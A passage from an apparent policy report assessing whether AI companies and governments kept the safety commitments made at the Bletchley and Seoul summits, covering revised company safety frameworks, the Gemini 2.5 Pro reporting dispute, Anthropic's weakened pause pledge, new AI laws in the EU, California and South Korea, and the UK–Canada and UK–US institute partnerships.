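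One of Google DeepMind's thresholds, for example, had covered models that could substantially accelerate AI research, such as to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The revised version compared the acceleration with "historical rates" and dropped the example. This made the threshold less precise, even though the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened".

Zhu designed the study's categories and was the only human to apply them, with help from Anthropic's Claude models, which also carried out the reliability checks. Agreement in these checks was high on whether a commitment had become weaker, but lower on whether the company had properly announced the change, so the 75% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure.

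xAI's record does not depend on such fine distinctions. Zhu found 88 material changes across four revisions of its framework and no explanation for any of the revisions. The Seoul text asks for public updates that include reasons, so this looks like a plain breach.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and called it experimental. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Their main complaints were that Google had published safety information late and had not made clear who outside the company had tested the model.

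Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous safety checks, including some by UK AISI and other outside testers. But it told Time magazine that UK AISI had received the model only after its release in March. Google had earlier said the report was missing because the release was experimental.

Whether Google broke its word depends on the commitment. It promised to assess risks before deployment, and no public evidence shows that it failed to do so. The commitments did not require it to give the British institute early access. They mention tests by "home governments", defined by the location of a company's headquarters, and Google's are in the United States. They also ask companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

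The case against Google is stronger on transparency. Companies promised to publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations and to explain how outsiders took part in assessing risks. For several weeks, people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro without this information. But the commitments include no deadline for model reports and no rule on whether an experimental release counts as deployment. Google probably kept its promises as worded but defeated much of their purpose, since a safety report is most useful to people still deciding whether to use the model.

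The complaint had no formal consequence, because no official had the task of answering it.

### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and it became the best-known model for later frameworks. The company promised to pause if a model's capabilities outgrew its safeguards. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this promise with a much weaker one. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute describe the new position as "consideration" of a pause, depending on what competitors do.

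Anthropic argued that if one company paused, the world could become less safe, because developers with weaker protections would continue and set the pace of development. It also said that the science of testing had not produced results as clear as the old policy assumed, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. A single company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting model weights against the most capable states.

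The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders will review. Although the policy is evidently less demanding, Anthropic's framework grade from the Future of Life Institute rose from C+ to B- after the change, mainly because reviewers valued its detail and governance. One reviewer nevertheless wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

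Zhu counted 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. It explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, so it met the Seoul requirement to give reasons, at least for its most important change. But it did not mention some other changes in that explanation, such as dropping a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic normally publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, and did so for the previous revision, but not for this one.

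Anthropic's revision is difficult to reconcile with the text of the Seoul pledge, although the pledge applies only when risks have actually crossed a threshold. The companies did reserve the right to change their approaches. They may also define thresholds using any "relevant risk factors", so a company could argue that its model adds little danger when competitors offer similar ones. But the right to change covers how companies meet the commitments, and the promise not to develop or deploy a model is itself a commitment. That promise contains no exception for a company whose competitors carry on.

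Anthropic's main American rivals had signed the same promise in Seoul, which also weakens the argument about competitors. The promise was supposed to reassure each company that the others would stop too. If each now waits for the others, it doesn't bind any of them. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause that many companies, including Chinese ones, would make at the same time and that everyone could verify. Such an agreement would address Anthropic's objection better than a unilateral promise. But neither company has said exactly what would trigger the pause or who would decide when it ends, and neither has offered to pause first.

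### The G7 code and the White House accord

The Seoul commitments were one of several voluntary schemes. The G7 countries had agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, through the Hiroshima process. It covers many of the same topics, including risk assessment, security and incident reporting, but has no provision for companies to set a level of risk at which they would stop.

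The G7 scheme is better at collecting information. Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting system for it. Companies answer a common questionnaire on seven areas, so their answers are much easier to compare than the frameworks they design for themselves. The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not test whether they are true. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had submitted reports by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had not.

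On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments. The accord concentrates on how companies supervise themselves. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Auditing is one of the main gaps that SaferAI found in the frameworks, so the accord could help if the auditors are independent and publish their findings. Like the Seoul commitments, it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. In early December 2026, it was too recent for anyone to assess compliance.

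Companies' compliance with an older American scheme gives some idea of how well they might keep their Seoul promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined 16 companies that had made promises to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The six best performers, which all scored at least 66%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety frameworks. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to do better. The association may have helped its members comply, but they are also large companies with more staff for such work.

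### Which promises have become law?

The EU, California and South Korea now require some of what companies promised in Seoul. The EU's requirements are in the AI Act, and a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models a recognised way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the whole code. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta hasn't signed any of it.

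| Seoul promise | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks | Yes, throughout a model's life | Yes, with a summary at release | Yes, throughout a system's life |
| Define limits | Yes, levels of acceptable risk | Yes, thresholds for dangerous capabilities | No |
| Publish a framework | It goes to the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | Yes | No, companies report to the ministry |
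| Stop if risks are too high | Yes, proceed only if risks are acceptable | No | No |
| Explain changes | Yes, to the AI Office within five business days | Yes, publicly within 30 days | No |

The EU code comes closest to the full Seoul pledge. Signatories still define acceptable risk themselves, but the AI Office can question their judgement and, as a last resort, the Commission can order them to withdraw a model. Anthropic is therefore still bound in Europe by some form of its promise to stop, even though it has loosened that promise in its own policy.

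California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly requires companies to publish their plans and follow them. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a large developer breaks its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Developers must also publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, so a delay like Google's would now be much riskier. But providing access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a company still has some room to argue that a release is experimental.

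New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The Future of Life Institute also lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws that are in force or due to take effect. South Korea's law, which took effect in January 2026, applies its safety duties to systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. Its fines are small, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

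### Did the pledges cause these laws?

The basic duties in the EU's AI Act cannot have resulted from the Seoul pledges. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and member states gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies made their pledges. The EU's code of practice came later and could draw on the pledges. It has the same main parts as a company framework: risk assessment, thresholds, safeguards and a decision on whether to proceed.

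The connection is more direct in California. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces the text of SB 53, in which the legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Legislators thus used the companies' promises as evidence that the requirement was feasible, and their uneven compliance as the reason for a law. In May 2024 Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, had predicted that the Seoul commitments would help to lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

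Safety frameworks and attempts to require them by law predate the Seoul summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and a Californian senator had introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, three months before the summit. It would have required written safety protocols, but the governor vetoed it. South Korea's parliament had discussed AI bills for several years before it passed its law seven months after the summit. The Seoul commitments probably spread an existing practice to more companies and made it easier for legislators to require, but some of these laws would very likely exist without them.

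Since 2025, legislation has also influenced the companies' frameworks. Zhu found that a separate compliance framework Anthropic published in December 2025 follows California's law almost word for word in places, and the Future of Life Institute observed that several companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) warned in July that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. California's law was already in force by then, and the EU's enforcement powers took effect the following month.

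A law that holds companies to their own frameworks may also encourage them to promise less, since a vague threshold is less likely to expose them to a fine than a precise one. Zhu's figures do not show such an effect so far. Of the commitments they changed, companies weakened 78% in revisions completed before the Californian law took effect and 72% in later ones. Their explanations did not improve, however. The share of changes that companies failed to identify properly rose from 60% to 67%, though the difference means little with only eight revisions to compare. The law requires a company to justify a revision, but not to list every commitment it has changed. Zhu proposes requiring that list, and Anthropic's marked-up copies suggest that companies could provide it with very little effort.

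## What has the UK–Canada partnership delivered?

The UK and Canada agreed to cooperate on AI safety in May 2024 and renewed the agreement in October 2026. In between, Canada helped pay for a research programme that UK AISI leads, and both countries supported the Network and the shared scientific report. But there is no public record that the two institutes have exchanged staff, or that the Canadian institute has used the computing time the UK offered. The governments also said they would work towards a memorandum of understanding but do not appear to have signed one.

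UK–Canada cooperation should have been one of the easier Bletchley commitments to keep. Both countries joined the Declaration and the statement on safety testing, they already share intelligence, and neither is trying to protect a lead in AI from the other. Any delay is therefore probably not due to mistrust.

### The promises of May 2024

Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, and François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, announced the partnership on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit. According to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), the two countries would:

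- create "pathways" for sharing expertise on testing, and choose further priorities for joint research;
- put measures in place to make professional exchanges and secondments easier;
- share computing resources, including UK AISI's priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of British supercomputers;
- work towards a memorandum of understanding on AI safety;
- collaborate with the US AI Safety Institute on "systemic AI safety", the protection of the social systems in which people use AI;
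- help to develop an international network of institutes and future editions of the scientific report;
- regularly exchange information about safety standards.

The offer of supercomputer time is the firmest of these promises, because the governments wrote that UK AISI "will share" its allocation with the Canadian institute for joint research. They only "intend" to work with the Americans on systemic safety, and they could keep their promise to work towards a memorandum without ever signing one. None of the promises came with a date, a budget or a number of staff.

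The Canadian institute did not yet exist when Donelan and Champagne agreed to cooperate. Canada had set money aside for it in its April 2024 budget but had not said who would run it or what it would do, so they agreed to settle the details as Canada announced more. It is therefore fairer to measure any delay from the institute's launch six months later.

### The Canadian AISI

Champagne launched the Canadian AISI in Montréal on 12 November 2024. Its initial budget was C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The institute is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, where a dedicated office oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners.

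Two other organisations do or pay for most of the research. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, carries out projects the government chooses, for example on cybersecurity. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), an independent research organisation, gives grants to academics. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) reported that CIFAR's share is C$27 million. If that money comes out of the C$50 million, the office and the Research Council have C$23 million between them, or C$4.6 million a year.

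The Canadian AISI's original budget of C$10 million a year is about a twelfth of UK AISI's, at about C$1.85 to the pound. UK AISI tests frontier models with its own staff, while the Canadian AISI spends more than half of its money on university research. The Canadian institute can therefore offer the UK good researchers, but probably few testers to send on secondment.

The Canadian AISI also lacks a legal basis of its own. The government launched it alongside a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which stalled when Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, suspended parliament in January 2025. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said the government did not plan to revive the bill, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. He wanted "light, tight, [and] right" regulation and pushed Canadian companies to adopt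 AI quickly.

The institute announced its first research grants in June 2025, when ten projects received C$100,000 each. In one, Yoshua Bengio is studying the hidden reasons behind large language models' decisions, according to CKPG Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025). *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reported that CIFAR had spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects involving more than 55 experts by the end of 2025. This is 9% of the C$27 million in the first of five years, less than half the 20% that an even pace would require, though new grant programmes usually start slowly.

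Davidson highlights three projects. The Vector Institute in Toronto assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. Mila, an AI institute in Montréal, studies the risks of companion chatbots and develops safeguards for vulnerable users. The CIPHER project is building a system to help civil society groups detect coordinated disinformation, with a person checking the results. Much of this work concerns harms people already experience, which critics at Bletchley had accused governments of neglecting. The programme also covers loss of human control.

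The institute itself has published little. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the institute's first blog post appeared on 8 July 2026, almost 20 months after the launch, and covered what information evaluators should share about their tests. There is no public record of the institute testing a frontier model before its release.

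Canada has nonetheless continued to fund the institute. In June 2026 the government promised it C$50 million to monitor new risks and advance research, according to Narcity's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*. The money was part of a national AI strategy that includes C$2.3 billion in spending (Riehl, 2026, *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*). The institute's share was about 2%, as it was in the C$2.4 billion AI package in the 2024 budget. Narcity found that the strategy gave few timelines, so it is hard to tell how much the institute's annual budget will rise.

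In September 2026, Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million in LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to develop AI that is safe by design, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Half of that sum would be more than the Canadian AISI has received in total.

### The missing memorandum

Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, and Mark Carney, who had succeeded Trudeau, met in Ottawa on 15 June 2025 and announced a Growth and Innovation Partnership, which mostly covered trade, semiconductors, quantum technology and energy. On AI, they promised a "partnership agreement" to strengthen cooperation between the two institutes, according to the UK government's *Joint statement between the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom* (2025). This was the second time in 13 months that the two governments had promised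 such a document.

In the same statement, each government promised to sign a memorandum with Cohere, the leading Canadian developer of AI models. Under Canada's memorandum, Cohere would collaborate with the Canadian AISI. Canada signed in August 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025). Neither government appears to have announced a signed agreement between the institutes.

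In December 2025 the two countries signed a memorandum of understanding on digital government and the digital economy. It is easy to confuse with the 2024 memorandum, which was on a different subject. Solomon and Ian Murray, then the British minister for digital government, agreed to the cooperation at a meeting of G7 ministers in Montréal. They also discussed AI safety, and the Canadian announcement says that the institutes will "continue to collaborate".

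Both governments have signed memoranda on AI safety with other countries. In July 2026 the Canadian AISI's website listed one with Australia but none with the UK. That month the institute signed another with its South Korean counterpart, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) notes that the UK had signed a memorandum with Australia by late May, when Australia's institute was still being set up.

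The UK signed a memorandum with the United States in April 2024, which weakens the explanation that close allies may not need one because their officials can call each other. The British and American institutes tested two models together within eight months of signing. The memorandum did not by itself cause those tests, but it gave officials a clear basis for sharing results. The British and Canadian institutes have published no joint test of their own.

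### The Alignment Project

The partnership's clearest result is a research programme called the Alignment Project. UK AISI leads this international coalition, which funds research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Canada joined in mid-2025, contributing C$1 million through CIFAR. BetaKit put the coalition's total at C$29 million, so Canada's share is about 3%. Other contributors include Amazon Web Services and the Safe AI Fund, an American venture capital firm. Bengio joined the advisory board.

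In February 2026, four Canadian projects joined the programme. Each receives C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, as well as computing resources and expert support (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). First-year grants total C$660,000, which leaves enough of CIFAR's C$1 million to extend two projects but not all four.

- Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to look for provable limits on bad behaviour when several AI agents work together.
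- Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta studies models that develop unwanted behaviour after deployment. He wants to establish statistically whether further training on a small number of examples reliably corrects such behaviour, or whether developers need more fundamental safeguards.
- Yonatan Kahn of the University of Toronto generates data from simulated particle physics. Researchers know exactly what produced these data, so they can check whether a model has learned the underlying structure.
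- Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta estimates the probability of failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to find.

Jiang's project shows why such research could matter to UK AISI's own testers. If a model breaks a safety rule once in every million requests, a tester who sends it 10,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. A service that uses the model to answer 100 million requests a day would produce about 100 failures daily. Her project applies standard statistical tools for rare events, which evaluators of language models seldom use. If the tools work well, testers could compare models that all appear perfect in ordinary tests.

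The Canadian projects belong to CIFAR's research programme as well as the British one, so most of Canada's contribution seems to support researchers in Canada. BetaKit's headline, however, described it as a pledge to Canada's "UK counterpart". The arrangement still counts as cooperation, because the projects gain computing power and advice from a larger international programme. By early December 2026 the grants had run for less than a year, which is too short a time to judge the research.

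The Alignment Project does not fulfil the 2024 promise on systemic AI safety. Alignment concerns how a model behaves, whereas systemic safety concerns how hospitals, courts or elections cope once people use AI in them. Some of the Canadian AISI's other research, such as its work on disinformation, is closer to systemic safety. But that research is part of a national programme, and there is no public record of the joint programme with the US institute. The joint programme has also become less likely since that institute became US CAISI and took on other priorities.

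### Computing

The UK and Canada have made at least two agreements on computing besides the promise of May 2024. Donelan and Champagne signed a memorandum in Ottawa in 2024, but it committed the two countries mainly to "explore" how to give researchers and companies secure and affordable access to computing power, according to Greenberg's *UK and Canada Sign AI Agreement*. The memorandum did not reserve computing time for either country.

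In December 2025, the UK's National Supercomputing Centre in Edinburgh signed the second agreement with the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which supports computing for Canadian researchers. Experts from both countries would share ideas on how to build and run powerful computers, according to the UK government's *Stronger tech ties and international agreements on AI to modernise public services*. The exchange could help both countries, but the agreement does not give the Canadian AISI access to the British AI Research Resource.

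The British announcement of December 2025 also covered a semiconductor research network with a budget of £1.16 million, a named leader at the University of Southampton and a plan for secondments. The governments have published nothing comparable for AI safety, although they had promised to make secondments in that field easier a year and a half before the announcement.

### The partnership in 2026

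Interest in the partnership grew after UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the UK would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In June, AI policy organisations met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the scientific report. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* described the participants' hopes for a coalition independent of the United States and China.

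On 3 June a member of the British parliament asked what progress the government had made in working with Canada on AI. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied on 12 June that the two institutes collaborate, and mentioned the computing memorandum of 2024 and the supercomputing agreement of 2025, according to Hansard. He did not name a joint test, publication or staff exchange, and he did not mention the Alignment Project either. A minister asked about progress has good reason to mention finished projects, though parliamentary answers are often short and some work may be confidential.

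Carney and Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, discussed AI in Liverpool on 16 September 2026. 10 Downing Street's *PM meeting with Prime Minister Carney of Canada* (2026) says they agreed that governments and technology companies should work together on shared concerns and online safety. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney meets with Prime Minister of the United Kingdom* (2026) is slightly more definite, saying they agreed to "deepen cooperation on frontier technologies", including the safe and responsible development of AI. Neither account mentions the two institutes, and both give much more space to defence than to AI.

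### The renewal of 13 October 2026

Four weeks later, while Solomon was visiting London, the governments announced a renewed partnership. The Cabinet Office published the text as *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published the same text as *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The partnership's title now refers to "AI security", as does the British institute's name, but the Canadian institute's name still includes "safety".

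The governments presented the renewal as one of several recent moves on AI. In September, Carney had signed an international call for control of frontier models. Solomon had convened a meeting of like-minded ministers, and in June the two countries had joined a Five Eyes appeal on AI and cybersecurity. The renewal has three parts.

**Security standards.** The two countries will collaborate on "interoperable" standards, which allow a company or agency in one country to recognise security practices from the other. For example, a Canadian bank buying an AI system that a British firm has tested could rely on that test instead of paying for a new one. The governments will also identify priorities for future work on common international standards. They did not say which standards they have in mind or which bodies would write them.

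The UK and Canadian governments will improve how they share information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the UK, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand, whose members have long-standing procedures for handling each other's secrets. The two governments will also share lessons on making their societies and economies more resilient.

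The governments will establish regular exchanges on the capabilities of frontier AI, new risks, evaluation methods and best practice. They are also "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities".

The reference to the Five Eyes is the most important addition because a secure channel lets testers share the findings that matter most. A test report may describe how a model found an unknown weakness in widely used software, or where its help with a pathogen was most useful. UK AISI cannot publish such details, and it may not want to send them to another country's industry department through ordinary channels.

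Canada soon had a practical need for such information. In late November, an apparent cyber attack on a federal export control system affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents. The government said the attackers had used AI. On 3 December, Solomon gave the Canadian AISI C$2 million for cyber defence research, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). It is not publicly known whether the UK helped or received any information about the attack.

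Secure channels have two drawbacks. First, the public will find it harder to tell whether the partnership works, because successful exchanges will stay secret. Second, the Five Eyes includes the United States, and only weeks earlier the White House had reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI. The UK and Canada can exchange their own findings without American consent, but secret American material usually comes with limits on who else may see it.

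The dispute over British access probably did not prompt the renewal, although the renewal came two days after the dispute's reported end. Ministers do not usually arrange such visits in two days, and the text does not mention the dispute. Closer ties with Canada would also do little to restore lost access, since the Canadian AISI has no known early access to American models that it could share.

### The wording of 2024 and 2026

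The 2026 text is weaker than the 2024 text on staff exchanges. In 2024 the governments said they "will put measures in place to facilitate professional exchanges and secondments". In 2026 they said they were exploring staff exchanges, which suggests they had not yet decided to go ahead. If secondments had become routine in the meantime, the governments would probably have said they would continue or expand them.

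The 2024 partnership was also supposed to create ways to share expertise on testing, but in 2026 the governments still spoke of "establishing" regular exchanges on evaluation methods. Officials had presumably talked in between, though not regularly. The governments had also promised in 2024 to exchange information on standards regularly, but in 2026 they had yet to identify their priorities for common international standards.

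The 2026 text is clearer on other points. It commits the governments to exchange information about what frontier models can do, as well as how to test them, and raises the possibility of coordinated evaluations. In a coordinated evaluation, the institutes could divide the work on one model or run the same test separately to see whether their results agree. The term "societal resilience" in the new text also resembles the earlier idea of systemic safety, but this time the United States is not involved.

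The renewal omits the original's promises on the AI Research Resource, other shared computing and a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. It also leaves out the scientific report and the Network, perhaps because both now have arrangements of their own. Like the original, it contains no budget, deadlines or named officials.

### What the governments have delivered

The lack of a public record is stronger evidence of non-delivery for some promises than for others. Governments normally publish a memorandum of understanding, so if neither side has listed one after two and a half years, it very probably does not exist. Secondments are harder to trace, since an official can spend three months at another institute without a press release. In the table, "not delivered" means that the governments' own documents indicate there was no result, and "no public record" means that the work may have happened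 without being reported. The assessments are as of early December 2026.

| Promise of May 2024 | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Share expertise on testing | Both governments say that the institutes collaborate, but in October 2026 they were still "establishing" regular exchanges | Partly delivered |
| Identify priorities for joint research | Canada joined the Alignment Project in 2025, and four Canadian projects began in 2026 | Delivered for alignment |
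| Make exchanges and secondments easier | No announced measure or secondment; the governments were "exploring" staff exchanges in October 2026 | No public record, and probably little progress |
| Share computing resources | A supercomputing agreement of December 2025 covers expertise; the Alignment Project gives some Canadian researchers computing resources | Partly delivered |
| Give the Canadian AISI access to the AI Research Resource | No announced allocation or joint project that used it | No public record |
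| Work towards a memorandum on AI safety | The Canadian AISI listed one with Australia but not the UK in July 2026; the October renewal refers to none | Not delivered |
| Research systemic AI safety with the United States | No announced joint programme; the US institute has since changed its tasks | No public record |
| Support the scientific report | Bengio chairs the report, the UK provided its first secretariat, and the series has continued | Delivered |
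| Help to develop the Network | Canada is a founding member, and its institute co-led work on AI-generated content at the first meeting | Delivered |
| Regularly exchange information on standards | The governments made standards a priority again in 2026 | No public record |

The three successes (the Alignment Project, the scientific report and the Network) each had other participants and someone to organise the work. Canada could join by sending money, experts or officials. The secondments, the computing time and the memorandum depended on the two institutes alone, and no official was publicly assigned to arrange them.

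This also limits how much credit the partnership deserves. Canada was already taking part in the scientific report before May 2024, and as one of the governments behind the Seoul Declaration, it would almost certainly have joined the Network anyway. The partnership is more likely to have influenced Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project, which UK AISI leads. Canada contributed a few weeks after Starmer and Carney promised closer cooperation, though other funders joined without a government partnership.

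### Continuity or slow delivery?

Ministers can reasonably say that the partnership has lasted through political change. Since May 2024 the UK has had three prime ministers and Canada two. The British institute changed its name and its department, and Canada's government shifted its focus to AI adoption. The agreement has no budget or secretariat and could easily have lapsed, but the two governments confirmed it in 2025 and renewed it in 2026. Both institutes now have more money than when they started working together.

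But the renewal is also evidence of slow delivery. Almost 29 months after the first statement, and 23 months after the launch of the Canadian AISI, the governments repeated several of their earlier promises, some in weaker terms. The change of ministers explains only some of the delay, since the Canadian institute agreed memoranda with Australia and South Korea in the same period.

A more likely cause is the difference between the institutes. UK AISI needs skilled testers and early access to models. The Canadian AISI appears to have few such testers, and it has no known early-access arrangement with a leading American developer. Its strength is university research, which is where the cooperation has worked. More money could change this, but only if the Canadian government spends some of it on its own testing staff.

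The partnership's purpose has also shifted. In 2024 the governments mainly wanted to build up a new field of research with shared computers, grants and American help. By October 2026 they were more concerned with models that can attack computer networks, and therefore with secure channels and common security practices. So the renewal is partly a new agreement, and the promises it omits will probably never be delivered in their original form.

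The two governments have remained committed to working together, but their institutes have been slow to deliver joint work. The institutes could improve on this record without waiting for Washington, for example by jointly testing the next model from Cohere, a Toronto-based company that has agreed to work with the Canadian AISI and promised to expand in the UK. The governments would learn less about the most dangerous capabilities from this than from a test of the newest American systems, but the institutes would have to agree on methods, share staff time and exchange results, which they have been promising to do since 2024.

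## What have other bilateral agreements added?

The UK's 2024 memorandum with the United States led to joint tests of two unreleased AI models, which is still the clearest result of any bilateral agreement on AI safety. In 2026 Australia made similar agreements with the UK and Canada, and the UK issued joint statements with Germany and Norway. These newer texts contain much the same commitments as the US memorandum. By early December 2026 none had led to a publicly known joint test or staff exchange.

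### What a memorandum can do

Dozens of governments have to agree on a summit declaration, so it rarely specifies who will do the work. Two institutes signing a memorandum can name the officials responsible, choose a channel for sharing sensitive results, arrange for staff to work at each other's offices and plan a joint test.

A bilateral memorandum can help two institutes test a model together. Developers usually give an institute a model on confidential terms, so a second institute needs the developer's agreement before it can take part. The testers also need a common method and a secure way to exchange results. A memorandum gives officials permission to spend time on these arrangements, but it can't replace the developer's consent. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to share information only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", so a company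 could still use its contract to stop one institute from passing its secrets to the other.

### The UK–US memorandum of April 2024

Michelle Donelan and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, signed the memorandum in Washington on 1 April 2024. It was the world's first bilateral agreement on AI safety, according to a Reuters report cited in SiliconANGLE's *US and UK governments agree deal to collaborate on AI safety testing* (2024). Donelan told parliament that it would let the institutes follow through on the Bletchley commitments (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024). The official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), lists what the institutes intended to do:

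- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and procedures;
- perform at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model;
- collaborate on technical research;
- explore staff exchanges;
- share information across the whole range of their work, within the limits of law and contracts.

The two governments also wanted to make similar agreements with other countries and to work on international standards for safety testing.

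The joint test was the only promise that specified a number, and the institutes did more than they had promised. They tested two models in late 2024, before release, when a test can still influence the developer. The promise on staff exchanges was much weaker, since the institutes could keep it by discussing exchanges and deciding against them. Neither government appears to have announced an exchange.

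ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reported that Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI company Iris.ai, welcomed the memorandum but said such efforts needed to include Europe to be effective globally. The UK's statements with Germany and Norway did not follow until 2026.

### The 2025 technology deal

The memorandum seems to have remained in effect after the American institute became US CAISI in June 2025. On 18 September 2025, the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal that includes new text on the institutes and also covers nuclear energy and quantum computing.

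The institutes appear in the last of the deal's eight points on AI. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, they were to work towards best practices in measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange talent. The White House said in *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" their partnership. The wording on staff is stronger, since the institutes had previously agreed only to explore exchanges. The focus also changed. The partnership's stated mission became to "promote secure AI innovation", and the new text contains no promise of joint tests. But it leaves existing agreements unchanged, so the promises of 2024 presumably still stand.

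The deal creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to spend money. The governments made it conditional on "substantive progress" towards a separate trade agreement, and in mid-December 2025 the United States suspended implementation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the UK first had to make substantial progress in the trade talks, according to AJ Bell's *US suspends implementation of UK tech cooperation deal*. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) reported that American officials were frustrated with British trade barriers, including rules on food and industrial goods. The British side complained that the Americans wanted concessions outside the technology partnership (Washington Examiner, *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns*, 2025).

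A new promise to exchange AI testers therefore came to depend partly on food standards. A ministerial working group was due to meet within six months of the deal becoming operative, but that period arguably never began. The UK said in April 2026 that it remained committed to the deal, but neither government appears to have announced a resumption by early December.

The institutes could still cooperate under the 2024 memorandum, but outsiders can hardly tell how much they do because US CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments. The memorandum also does not protect the UK from disputes like the one in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from UK AISI. It concerns what the institutes share with each other and does not commit American companies to giving UK AISI their models. The request therefore probably did not breach the memorandum, though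 it hardly fitted the spirit of the agreement.

Military cooperation between Britain and the US was meanwhile getting closer, though this evidently did not guarantee access for the safety testers. On 22 September, two days before the request became public, Andy Burnham was due to announce a partnership between a British defence taskforce and the AI office of the US Department of War, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*.

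### The turn to "middle powers"

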